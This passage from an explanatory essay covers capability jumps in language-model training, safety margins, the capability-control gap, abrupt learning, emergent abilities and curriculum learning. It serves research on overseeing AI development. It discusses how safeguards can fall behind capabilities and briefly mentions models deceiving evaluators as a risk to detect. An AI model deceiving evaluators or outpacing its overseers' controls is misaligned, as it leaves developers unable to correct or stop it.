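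The assumption allows for some surprises, but a model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump. Surprises should also be rare enough for the company to deal with each at reasonable expense, and each should affect a narrow ability rather than all abilities at once. The less predictable the gains are, the wider the safety margins have to be, and if the gains are unpredictable enough, the company can't afford adequate protection.

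The argument for tolerating narrow surprises is that if a model suddenly becomes excellent at one thing, its other weaknesses will probably still act as bottlenecks and prevent it from carrying out a complicated real-world task. This is reasonable while the model lacks many abilities, but much less reassuring when it lacks only one, as with Bieger and colleagues' AI that can read but has no internet connection. The last missing ability may be a narrow one, and gaining it removes the bottleneck.

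Research effort counts as an input, so automating AI research could make capability rise very quickly in calendar time without breaking the assumption. In the illustration, capability rises 12 points per doubling, so a safe step of 15 points takes one and a quarter doublings. If compute doubles every six months, that step takes seven and a half months. If automated research produced the equivalent of a doubling every two weeks, the same step would take two and a half weeks, even though every term in the formula for the largest safe step would stay the same.

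Google DeepMind's answer is to have AI systems do much of the safety planning and monitoring too, so that preparation also speeds up. That would help, but preparation would then depend on AI systems that people must also check in the shorter time available.

A reader of *Continuity Assumptions* asked whether a continuous rise from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours would differ in practice from a jump. The post's author replied that it would, because developers who control the training can slow or halt it if their oversight is fast enough. Another reader said the limit is reached when the change happens faster than people can observe it, decide and act. The two answers are compatible, because an automatic rule that pauses training after every stage could work even at that speed, while a committee that meets weekly would be too slow.

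### Safeguards that improve too slowly

Smooth growth can be dangerous even when it is slow enough for everyone to watch. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a capability–control gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

Here *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI systems can do that matters, and *C*<sub>control</sub> for the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, constrain and interrupt them. If

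d*C*<sub>AI</sub>/d*t* > d*C*<sub>control</sub>/d*t*

then d*G*/d*t* > 0, which means that the gap widens. Neither curve has to contain a jump.

For example, suppose a model has an ability of 40 points and gains 3 points a month, while its safeguards can handle an ability of 60 points and improve by 1 point a month. After ten months both reach 70, and from then on the model's ability exceeds what its safeguards can handle, even though it never gained more than 3 points in a month. Dividing each month's gain into four weekly stages would not change when this happens.

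Sienicki and Sienicki caution that capability and control have no common scale, so the subtraction is a way of organising the question. The inequality is not evidence that capabilities are actually outpacing control. The gap may widen for some time and stay within an adequate margin, or it may already be unsafe even if it is constant. The argument still refutes the idea that growth is safe merely because it is smooth.

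Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows why waiting between stages for safeguards to catch up is not automatically safer. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State hazard builds up with each month spent at a level, whereas step hazard builds up with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes.

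Suppose each point of ability gained carries a step hazard of 0.02. Gaining 20 points then carries a total hazard of 0.4, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 33%. This probability is the same whether the developer uses one stage of 20 points or forty stages of half a point, unless a test after one stage leads the developer to cancel the remaining stages or make them safer. Spreading the same stages over more months also adds state hazard.

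In Gan's model, extra time helps because safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model. How much it helps depends on how productive that research is, which nobody has measured. Gan works through a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In this scenario, the final model's hazard without protection is about 57 times the permitted ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. That takes about 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety, and the schedule allows 30 months for everything. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

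Waiting can also reveal dangers that immediate testing would miss, because some side effects appear only with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The firm cannot undo an increase in scale, and it may gain more from success, or suffer less from harm, than society does. In the model, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is a cap on how much the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

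This is a reason to limit the pace as well as the size of each step, because a developer who takes many tiny steps in a week has little time to learn between them. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove, for a technology with finitely many levels, that among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one a regulator would never later have reason to abandon. The proof addresses the risk that a regulator will abandon a promise to stop, but not the risk that it will be unable to enforce one, because the model assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap.

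## Why networks gain some abilities suddenly even when trained gradually

The extra gain *J* in the last section's formula stood for an ability that appears all at once. Ordinary training can produce such an ability even though each step changes the weights only slightly, because small changes can reinforce one another. The loss may barely change for thousands of steps, then make most of its drop within a few hundred more. Researchers use the term "abrupt learning" for a plateau in measured performance that ends in a sudden improvement.

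### How a plateau ends

Researchers understand this best for attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. When a transformer predicts the next token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight. The weights sum to 1, and the head outputs a blend of the tokens in those proportions. An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly. If the answer depends on one token out of 512, that token makes up about 0.2% of the blend at first, and the rest is noise.

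Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reduced the problem to a task they could analyse mathematically. A model with a single simplified attention layer receives *T* random tokens, each a list of *m* numbers, and has to apply a fixed rule to the last one. It must learn the rule, and it must learn to attend to the last token. Let *w* measure how much of the rule it has learned, and *a* how strongly its attention favours the last token over any other. Both start at zero, and early in training they grow at these rates:

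d*w*/d*t* ≈ (1 + *a*) / (*T*√*m*)

d*a*/d*t* ≈ *w* / (*T*√*m*)

While *w* is zero, attention gets no training signal, because favouring the right token doesn't help until the model can use it. The rule has to improve first, and it improves slowly because little of the right token reaches it. Once *w* has risen a little, attention begins to shift towards the right token. More of that token then reaches the rule, so *w* rises faster, which makes attention shift faster too.

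The course of training shown below comes from solving the full equations numerically for 512 tokens of 64 numbers each. Time runs from the start of training until the error has fallen by 90%.

| Time elapsed | Attention on the right token | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 69% | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| 87% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 99% |
| 98% | 5% | 97% |
| 99% | 60% | 49% |
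| 100% | 91% | 10% |

This model changes continuously, and attention passes through every value as it rises. Yet a developer who tested it at twenty equal intervals would see a failing model in the first nineteen tests and a nearly finished one in the last. Smaller updates wouldn't help, because halving every update would double the number of steps in both the plateau and the drop, so the drop would still take up the last 2% of the time.

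In the toy model, the plateau's length grows roughly in proportion to *T*√*m*, where *T* is the sequence length and *m* is the dimension, so doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the plateau. If the relevant token appears several times in each sequence, the plateau shortens by about that factor. When Zucchet and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a more realistic version of the task, the sharp drop remained and repetition still made it come earlier, but the exact dependence on length and dimension changed.

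### When several heads have to cooperate

Many abilities need more than one attention head. Suppose a prompt gives a series of digits ending in 8 and 9, then repeats the series without the 9, and the model has to supply the missing digit. One head must first link each token to the one before it, so that the 9 in the first copy is marked as following an 8. A second head, called an induction head, then has to find the token that followed an 8 and copy it. Neither head can do the task alone, so training does little to perfect one until the other partly works.

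In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when such abilities appear in Pythia, a family of openly published language models with saved checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ten models of each size, each trained from a different random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They counted an ability as present once the model ranked the correct next token first.

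Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the series, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed among models of the same size. Results were similar on three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

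To find out what had changed, the team compared the first checkpoint that succeeded with the one before it, which was usually 1,000 training steps older. They ran the older checkpoint on the same prompt but replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the newer one. This recovered most of the difference in performance. The older model evidently lacked little besides the right attention patterns, and it needed them in several heads at once.

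This is good causal evidence, but for a narrow sense of "ability", because each jump was measured on a single prompt. When the team tried several prompts for the same copying task, success came at different times, and the sets of important heads overlapped only partly. A safety test with hundreds of questions could therefore show a steeper or gentler rise, depending on how closely the individual jumps coincide.

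The same team also trained small transformers on artificial grids of cells, where the researchers knew which tokens mattered. With 512 cells in each state, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Adding a fixed push toward the right tokens shortened this plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of sequence length. The push removed the long search for those tokens, while the updates stayed as small as before.

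### What changes during the plateau

A model can change while its loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16. The model soon learned to give the first answer, which was a copy of the first number, but for the rest it mostly repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one, and its internal representations of different positions had become nearly identical.

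Meanwhile, the share of the model's attention on the useful tokens rose gradually from near zero to about 80% over training. A noticeable part of that rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely fell. Gopalani and Hu shortened the plateau by multiplying the attention on these tokens by ten, and lengthened it by cutting that attention to half or a fifth. Starting a new model with the attention patterns from a trained one removed the plateau almost entirely, while starting it with other trained parts did not.

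Something similar happens in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly succeeds on new ones. Unlike in abrupt learning, the training loss is already low during the wait. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers analysed networks that had grokked modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face. The circuit that solved the problem in general had been growing throughout the plateau, alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped when the circuit was complete and the memorising parts disappeared.

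A sudden jump in behaviour during a training run can therefore follow gradual changes inside the network. In principle, a developer who knew what to measure could anticipate the jump. It is unclear whether anyone can do this in practice, because in these examples researchers knew the right answer to the task and, usually, what the finished mechanism looked like.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

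The experiments described so far follow single training runs. An older dispute concerns jumps between models of different sizes. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues published evidence that language models have emergent abilities. According to Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wei's team plotted accuracy against size for model families such as GPT-3 and PaLM and found step-like curves for arithmetic, translation and several other tasks.

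Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in ability came from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the test gives credit only if all ten are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test that gave credit for each correct token would show no jump.

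This correction is useful for forecasting. If accuracy per token rises smoothly, developers can extrapolate it to work out when the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply. But it is less reassuring about danger. A ten-step break-in fails if any step fails, so the sudden rise in successful attacks would be real even though the underlying skill improved smoothly.

Harsh scoring also doesn't explain every case. Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the correct token rose abruptly, even though it is a continuous measure. This isn't decisive on its own, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold improvement but is almost invisible on that scale. Experiments that used the loss give stronger evidence, because such early gains are visible in the loss.

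In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of each size instead of one. In one experiment, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked for longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden leap, because one model might fall in the failing group and the next larger one in the successful group.

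They found the same split in a real language model with about half a billion weights. They made 80 copies, each with the last attention layer and output layer reset to different random values, and retrained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, nearly every copy failed. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them at least learned to answer in the right format. The two groups remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. Much of the difference was whether a copy had learned the format, so this is not evidence that models acquire deep knowledge by luck.

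Both sides of the older dispute are partly right. Some abilities seem to be either present or absent in a given model, as Wei's side supposed. But the model size at which a jump appears may depend a lot on chance, and the probability that a training run succeeds may rise smoothly with size. In the addition task, successful models first appeared abruptly, at sizes well below the one at which most runs succeeded.

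A developer who scales up in small steps therefore learns little from one harmless small model about other models of the same size. If 10% of runs at that size would produce a dangerous ability, there is a 90% chance that a single run won't produce it. The chance that none of ten runs will is about 35%, and getting it below 5% takes 29 runs, which nobody does with a leading model. The random seed probably matters more for some abilities than for others, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different runs, but that some runs differ substantially.

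### How many jumps make a smooth curve

Networks may learn in jumps even though their average loss falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the smooth decline is the sum of many jumps too small to notice. In this model, knowledge comes in pieces called quanta, such as a fact or a simple procedure, and a network has learned each piece either completely or not at all.

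Suppose a network learns 1,000 such skills over 100,000 training steps, each one all at once and at a random moment, and a test has one question for each skill. In any 1,000 steps, the network will learn about 10 new skills, and nearly always between 4 and 16, so its average score will rise by about one percentage point. Halfway through training, the score will almost certainly be between 47% and 53%. A graph of the scores will look like a slightly uneven straight line.

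Suppose that one of the thousand skills is dangerous, and that the network learns it at step 62,300. The score for that skill is 0% until then and 100% afterwards. Learning it raises the average by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. At the halfway mark, the developer could infer from the average only that the network had an even chance of already having the dangerous skill.

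Some skills are useful more often than others in language, and Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the *k*-th most useful skill matters in a share of predictions proportional to 1/*k*<sup>*α*+1</sup>, then after *n* skills the loss still to be removed is proportional to *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>. This is a power law, the kind of smooth curve that researchers find when they scale up models. With *α* = 0.4, each doubling of the number of skills removes about 24% of the remaining loss. The 900th of 1,000 skills would then matter in only about one prediction in 40,000, so a network could learn a rare but dangerous skill without any visible change in the loss curve.

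Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 small artificial puzzles about whether a few bits add up to an odd number. The loss on each puzzle had its own plateau and sudden drop, while the average loss fell as their theory predicted. The pattern was less clear in real text. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes token by token, the loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several. Each of those tokens may depend on many quanta, or learning may be smooth. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete.

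Different processes can produce a smooth average loss, so the average doesn't show which one is at work. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also starts from separate skills, but its "Domino" model predicts a different relation between the effects of model size and training time, which seems to fit published results better. The paper doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either. Still, the quantization model shows that loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly, so smooth loss is not evidence against sudden gains in ability.

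### If only one skill is dangerous

A narrow ability can jump suddenly even when overall progress is approximately continuous. Such a jump matters most when that ability is enough to cause harm by itself. Many harmful tasks need a combination of abilities, which can be easier to anticipate.

Suppose an attack needs ten of the thousand skills in the example. On average, the network acquires the ninth of them 82% of the way through training and the tenth at 91%. The attack becomes possible suddenly, when the network acquires the tenth skill, so a developer who tested only the complete attack would have no warning. Testing the ten skills separately, with an alarm set to go off at nine, would give about 9,000 steps of warning on average.

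The example assumes that the network learns the parts independently, and so at different times, and that the developer has the right list of parts. Either assumption could be wrong. Gopalani and Hu's partial solutions do at least support the general approach, since their networks solved the easy pieces of a task well before the whole task.

### Whether internal measures give early warning

Behavioural tests can detect a partial skill only once it affects the output. Internal measures might detect it sooner, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism and then search saved checkpoints for its first traces, which is much easier than warning of an ability before anyone knows whether it will appear.

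In a single-author preprint, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when an ability would appear. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds and tracked the head that attends to the previous token, the first of two heads needed to repeat a sequence. The ability to repeat appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, about 975 steps after that head had partly formed. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice, so it detected the jump as it happened. Howe then fixed the prediction rule and tested it on two new set-ups of ten runs each. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of the 20 runs.

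The alarm's failures are more informative about safety than its successes. Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than repetition, then trained ten models on it, none of which could learn to repeat. The alarm went off for all ten. It became reliable again only when Howe also required an early sign in the model's behaviour. When Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, the delay between alarm and ability more than doubled, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have been wrong.

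Separate experiments on grokking suggest a particular problem for staged training. The alarm that worked best on familiar runs, with a median warning of 10,400 steps, failed worst after Howe changed the training method. Every new stage is a change of that kind, so an alarm tuned during one stage may give no warning in the next, just when new abilities are likely to appear.

Howe's rule also depended on knowing beforehand that repetition requires a previous-token head. Nobody has a comparable list of the components a network needs to plan a cyberattack or deceive an evaluator. For now, internal measures seem to be a poor substitute for testing most abilities, though they can usefully supplement tests for the few that are well understood.

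### How far small models are a guide

Most of this evidence comes from very small networks. Gopalani and Hu's main model had one layer, Howe's had two, and the largest that Baherwani and colleagues examined had 410 million weights, about 900 times fewer than the K2 flagship. The abilities were also elementary. A large model learns to copy a sequence very early in training, long before it could be dangerous.

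Some findings carry over to somewhat larger systems, which suggests that the mechanism is not limited to toy problems. Gopalani and Hu saw the same repetition and the same collapse of internal representations early in the training of Pythia and of OLMo, another open family of language models. Howe found that the previous-token head formed before the ability to repeat in three model families built by others. In one family, the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the head but could not yet repeat, and the ability was present at the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens.

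Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to more sophisticated abilities. Larger models learned the simple skills earlier and more reliably, which might make jumps at a given difficulty less erratic as models grow. But larger models also go on to harder tasks over longer texts, and in the experiments with artificial data, longer sequences made plateaus longer. An ability built from hundreds of small skills could improve gradually, or it could appear only once the model learns one that is hard to find.

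## What an easy-to-hard order of data does to jumps

Cutting a training run into finer stages does not shrink *J*, the extra gain from an ability that appears all at once. Changing the order of the training data might shrink it, if the new order lets a network acquire the ability one part at a time. Curriculum learning is the obvious way to try this. Researchers developed it to make networks learn faster and better, so most of the evidence concerns speed and final performance and bears only indirectly on jumps.

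### A method for learning faster

*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in an artificial language. A recurrent network feeds its own previous state back in as it reads. The language had sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", where "see" must agree with "boys", several words back. When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed even on the sentences it had trained on.

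Elman then divided the training into five phases. The first had 10,000 simple sentences. Each later phase replaced another quarter of these with complex sentences, until the last had only complex ones. This time the network learned the grammar and handled new sentences. It also succeeded when he trained it on the full language from the start but erased its memory after every three or four words at first, then gradually lengthened this span.

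Elman wanted to explain why humans have such a long childhood. He acknowledged that some problems require training on all the data from the start, because a network trained first on only part of it can learn a wrong rule and keep it.

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues gave the method its name in machine learning in their 2009 paper *Curriculum Learning*. They note that Rohde and Plaut seriously questioned Elman's conclusions in 1999. Later evidence suggests that recurrent networks can learn languages with complex sentences without a simplified start, and that holding back those sentences often hinders learning.

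"Curriculum Learning" formally defines a curriculum by giving each example a weight between 0 and 1 that controls how often the network sees it. As training goes on, no example's weight may fall and the variety of examples must grow, until every example has full weight. Such a curriculum keeps the easy examples when it adds harder ones, whereas Elman's last phase dropped them.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in small pictures. It did best when it spent the first half of its training on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. A network trained on both sets from the beginning did significantly worse, so the extra pictures alone could not explain the benefit.

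### A task with no partial progress

The clearest theory of how a curriculum works concerns a puzzle called parity. Suppose a lamp is connected to 4 of 100 switches and is on whenever an even number of those four are down. The learner sees many settings of the switches, and whether the lamp was on for each, but doesn't know which four matter. If we write +1 for up and −1 for down, the lamp's state is the product of the four connected switches, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄, where +1 means on.

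It is hard to learn which four of a hundred switches control a lamp if the lamp depends on whether an odd or even number of those four are up. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) explains why. When every switch is equally likely to be up or down, someone who has found three of the four predicts the lamp no better than someone who has found none. The learner can't tell a nearly right guess from a completely wrong one, and there are about 3.9 million possible sets of four. Networks apparently do better than blind search, since the paper cites evidence of hidden progress during training, but their measured ability still appears all at once.

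In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) propose a way to measure how large a step such a task requires. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is ordinary batch-by-batch training.) They write the task as a sum of products of inputs, arrange the products in the order that is best for the learner, and count the inputs in each product that no earlier product contained. The largest count is the task's *leap*.

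The four-switch parity has a leap of 4, because its only product brings in four inputs at once. Now take a different task:

*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄

This is called a staircase, and its leap is 1 because the first product can be learned by itself and each later one adds only one new input.

Abbe and his co-authors conjecture that, with *d* inputs, the number of training steps grows as *d* to the power max(leap − 1, 1). The total computing time grows as *d* to the power max(leap, 2), because each step involves all *d* inputs. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

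| Task | Leap | Training steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase in steps of one | 1 | 10² | 10⁴ |
| *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ | 2 | 10² | 10⁴ |
| *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ alone | 4 | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |

If the parity took a year to learn, the staircase would take less than an hour. The conjecture allows for rare exceptions, and the proof covers only a version limited to two-layer networks, a modified form of training, and a certain class of tasks with bell-curve inputs.

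Smaller leaps shorten plateaus but don't remove them, so improvements come closer together. In the same paper, a network learned a task with four products, which contained 1, 5, 9 and 14 of the 100 inputs. The error fell in separate drops, and the length of each plateau depended on how many new inputs the next product required.

By the table's rough count, a network would learn the whole staircase in about 100 steps. The K2 team saved a checkpoint of its model about every 250 steps, so all four improvements could fall between two checkpoints and look like one jump. The table ignores constants that could change this, but a developer who breaks a leap into smaller ones may also have to test much more often.

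### How the order of examples builds a staircase

A teacher who needs a network to learn a parity can't simply substitute a staircase, which is a different task. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes how the choice of examples can make a parity behave like a staircase.

Suppose the first lessons use settings in which each switch has only a 10% chance of being down. The lamp is then on 76% of the time when any given one of the four relevant switches is up, and 24% of the time when that switch is down. For an irrelevant switch, the lamp is on 70% of the time in either position, so the network can find the relevant switches one at a time. With balanced settings, all these figures would be 50%.

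The staircase becomes visible if we write each input as its average *μ* plus a deviation *c*:

*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ = *μ*⁴ + *μ*³(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄) + … + *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃*c*₄

The omitted terms contain products of two and three deviations. When up and down are equally likely, *μ* is zero and only the product of three deviations remains. When most switches are up, the terms with fewer deviations remain too, and the network can learn them first.

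The team used this idea in a method called Degree-Curriculum. Training starts with settings that have few switches down, and allows more each time the training error falls below a threshold. In one experiment, the parity depended on all 16 switches, and the four stages allowed at most 4, 8, 12 and 16 to be down. In another, it depended on all 30, and each stage allowed one more to be down. The network learned the 30-switch parity with the curriculum, but the same network failed to learn it without the curriculum, even from 100,000 examples.

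These experiments recorded how many examples the network needed, not how its ability rose from stage to stage. That rise can be estimated from an argument elsewhere in the same paper that many networks tend to learn the simplest polynomial that fits the examples they have seen. With four switches and at most one down, the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ − 3 always gives the right answer. With two down, it gives −3, but the right answer is +1.

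Suppose the 16-switch network learned exactly the simplest rule at each stage, and we count an answer as right if it has the right sign. Its score over all 65,536 possible settings would then be:

| Stage completed | Most switches down in training | Score on all settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 51% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% |
| 3 | 12 | 99% |
| 4 | 16 | 100% |

The curriculum replaces one jump of 50 points with two of about 24. If each stage allowed one more switch to be down, the largest gain would be about 10 points. Finer stages make the jump smaller here because each stage teaches a different part of the ability.

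Real networks would follow this calculation less neatly, because the team found that the type used in these experiments learns a mixture of the simple rule and more complicated ones. Each stage's gain could also arrive suddenly within that stage. Even so, the calculation supports the hope that a curriculum can split a jump into smaller ones. Testers could still misjudge the network after the first stage, when it would be perfect on everything it had studied but barely better than a coin toss on the task as a whole.

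### When the easy examples help

A comparison is unfair if only the network with the curriculum gets easy examples. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) therefore uses the same mixture of examples for both networks. Most examples had about half their switches down, and a small share had few down. The network with the curriculum trained on that small share first, then on the whole mixture.

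A network trained with the curriculum can provably learn a parity in a number of steps roughly proportional to *d*, while one trained without it needs at least about *d*². For 100 inputs, that is 100 steps against 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The order of the examples causes this gap, since nothing else differs, but the conditions are extreme. For the *d*² result, easy examples must make up no more than about one in a hundred million, and each training step must average over roughly 10¹⁶ examples. The proof also requires parities of at least six inputs and a version of training with added noise.

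Their experiments are closer to ordinary practice. A network learned a five-input parity from batches of 64 examples, with easy examples making up between 0.01% and 50% of the mixture. Without the curriculum, the network needed more steps as easy examples became rarer, but with it the number of steps stayed the same. At 50%, the curriculum did harm. It also hardly helped with one task that combined a two-input product with a six-input one. A curriculum seems most useful when the simplest part of a task is hard to learn and easy examples of it are rare.

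Sometimes the easy examples teach the wrong thing. Suppose the lamp depends on one group of switches when few are down, and on a separate group when many are. A curriculum that starts with few switches down teaches the network about the first group but doesn't help it learn the second. Cornacchia and Mossel call such tasks Hamming mixtures. They proved that for every curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture that ordinary fully connected networks, trained with a noisy method, cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. They conjecture that shifting the examples continuously, rather than in stages, would help.

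If a dangerous ability were like this, steady progress through the early stages would give no information about the last part, and the ability might still arrive in one jump. The curriculum designer has to know which parts the ability has. In the parity experiments, the researchers knew the parts because they chose the rule themselves.

Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that two stages are enough to learn a parity of any even size, using an amount of computation whose exponent does not grow with that size. The first stage identifies the relevant inputs, and the second teaches the network how to use them in balanced settings. This makes learning fast but leaves few intermediate systems to examine. On the 16-switch estimate, a curriculum meant to give warning would need many more stages. A developer who wants only the finished ability has no reason to include them, and if the conjecture about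 leaps is right, a staircase with steps of two takes about as much computation as one with steps of one.

### Sorting the text for language models

No one knows the full list of products, or anything like them, that make up a language model's abilities, so researchers have to guess which texts are easy. Elgaar and Amiri did this for six sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 1 billion weights, in training runs of up to 300 billion tokens. Their measures included word frequency, the age at which people learn words, and the variety of verbs in the text. At 1 billion weights, they had only enough compute to compare verb variety with random order.

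To look for stages of development, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights at successive checkpoints of the smallest model, then fitted a statistical model that assigns each moment of training to one of five phases. Training went through the same sequence of phases under every data order, but the time spent in each phase differed. Sorting by word frequency lengthened one phase, while the other two sorted orders lengthened a different phase before the final one.

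This is some evidence that sorting text doesn't create new stages of development. But the phases describe the weights of a very small model, not its abilities, and one phase can last for tens of thousands of steps. Within a phase, an ability could jump under one order of the data and improve gradually under another, and this analysis would show no difference.

Sorting did make training steadier in small models. In models with up to 70 million weights, the weight changes computed from different batches varied more when the text was in random order. In models with up to 160 million, random order also caused the output layer to deteriorate late in training, while the loss first improved and then got worse. At 410 million weights the differences had narrowed, and Elgaar and Amiri do not treat their 1-billion run as evidence of a lasting advantage. Steadier updates also don't guarantee that abilities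 develop gradually, as the attention experiments showed.

The effects varied by ability. On a test of one kind of question beginning with words such as "what" or "who", sorting the data by verb variety raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average, but it didn't help the model with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy by about 14 points on a test of expressions such as "at least". Both differences were measured at the end of training, so they don't show whether either ability developed suddenly.

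Elgaar and Amiri are cautious about attributing their results to difficulty, because their three measures only partly match the difficulty that trained models have with a text, and the sorting also rearranges the sources. They suggest that sorting by frequency may have hurt because it put code and templates first, which left less ordinary prose in early training. When they reversed the order of the verb-variety samples, much of the accuracy advantage disappeared. Direction evidently matters, but the reversal also changed the order of the sources, so the experiment can't separate the effect of source from that of difficulty.

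*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) separates the effect of data order from the effect of data selection. The researchers took three curricula under which performance had peaked and then dropped near the end. For each, they trained a new model on only the text read before the peak, in shuffled order. This model beat one trained on all the text in random order, so leaving out the hardest text helped. The model that had read the same selection from easy to hard did better still. Order can therefore matter in language models, although here it also led to a decline when the model reached the hardest text.

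A curriculum can even make training loss less smooth. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) sorted examples by estimates of how much each one influences the model. On small datasets, this beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and 4.6 for another. The training loss had severe spikes, but they had no significant correlation with benchmark results. A developer who treated such spikes as signs of new abilities would get many false alarms.

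### Why sorting may add little to ordinary text

The theory of leaps may explain these mixed results. Networks already tend to learn the simple parts of a task first, which makes the harder parts easier to learn. Abbe and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that ordinary training follows by itself. Web text contains many easy sentences, so a network can learn from those first, whatever order the samples arrive in. The mixed-input experiments are consistent with this explanation, since the curriculum stopped helping when easy examples were common.

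Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They examined 18 training runs of Pythia models and estimated how far each sampled text moved the weights towards their final values. By this measure, literary texts were more useful early in training, and texts about science and computing became more useful later. The hardest fifth of texts, as measured with a trained model, contributed most in the middle of training, when their share rose from about 20% to 25%.

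The study did not compare different orders, and a move towards the final weights is not the same as a gain in ability. But the shift suggests that models use different material at different times during training, even when no one arranges the order. It also gives little support for the idea that the hardest texts should always come last.

If this explanation is right, a curriculum should matter most for abilities whose simple forms are rare in ordinary text, and some dangerous abilities may be of this kind. A developer who collected easy examples of such an ability and put them first might spread its growth over several stages. But because curricula are meant to speed up learning, the model would probably also acquire the ability sooner, or acquire one it would otherwise never have learned.

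### The boundaries in current recipes

Developers of large models rarely sort their text sample by sample. They change the mixture in a few large steps instead. Elgaar and Amiri give examples from published recipes. Meta adjusted the mixture during the training run for Llama 3, its 2024 model family. OLMo 2 had a long pretraining stage and then a shorter mid-training stage with more high-quality text. Olmo 3 added a third stage for long documents.

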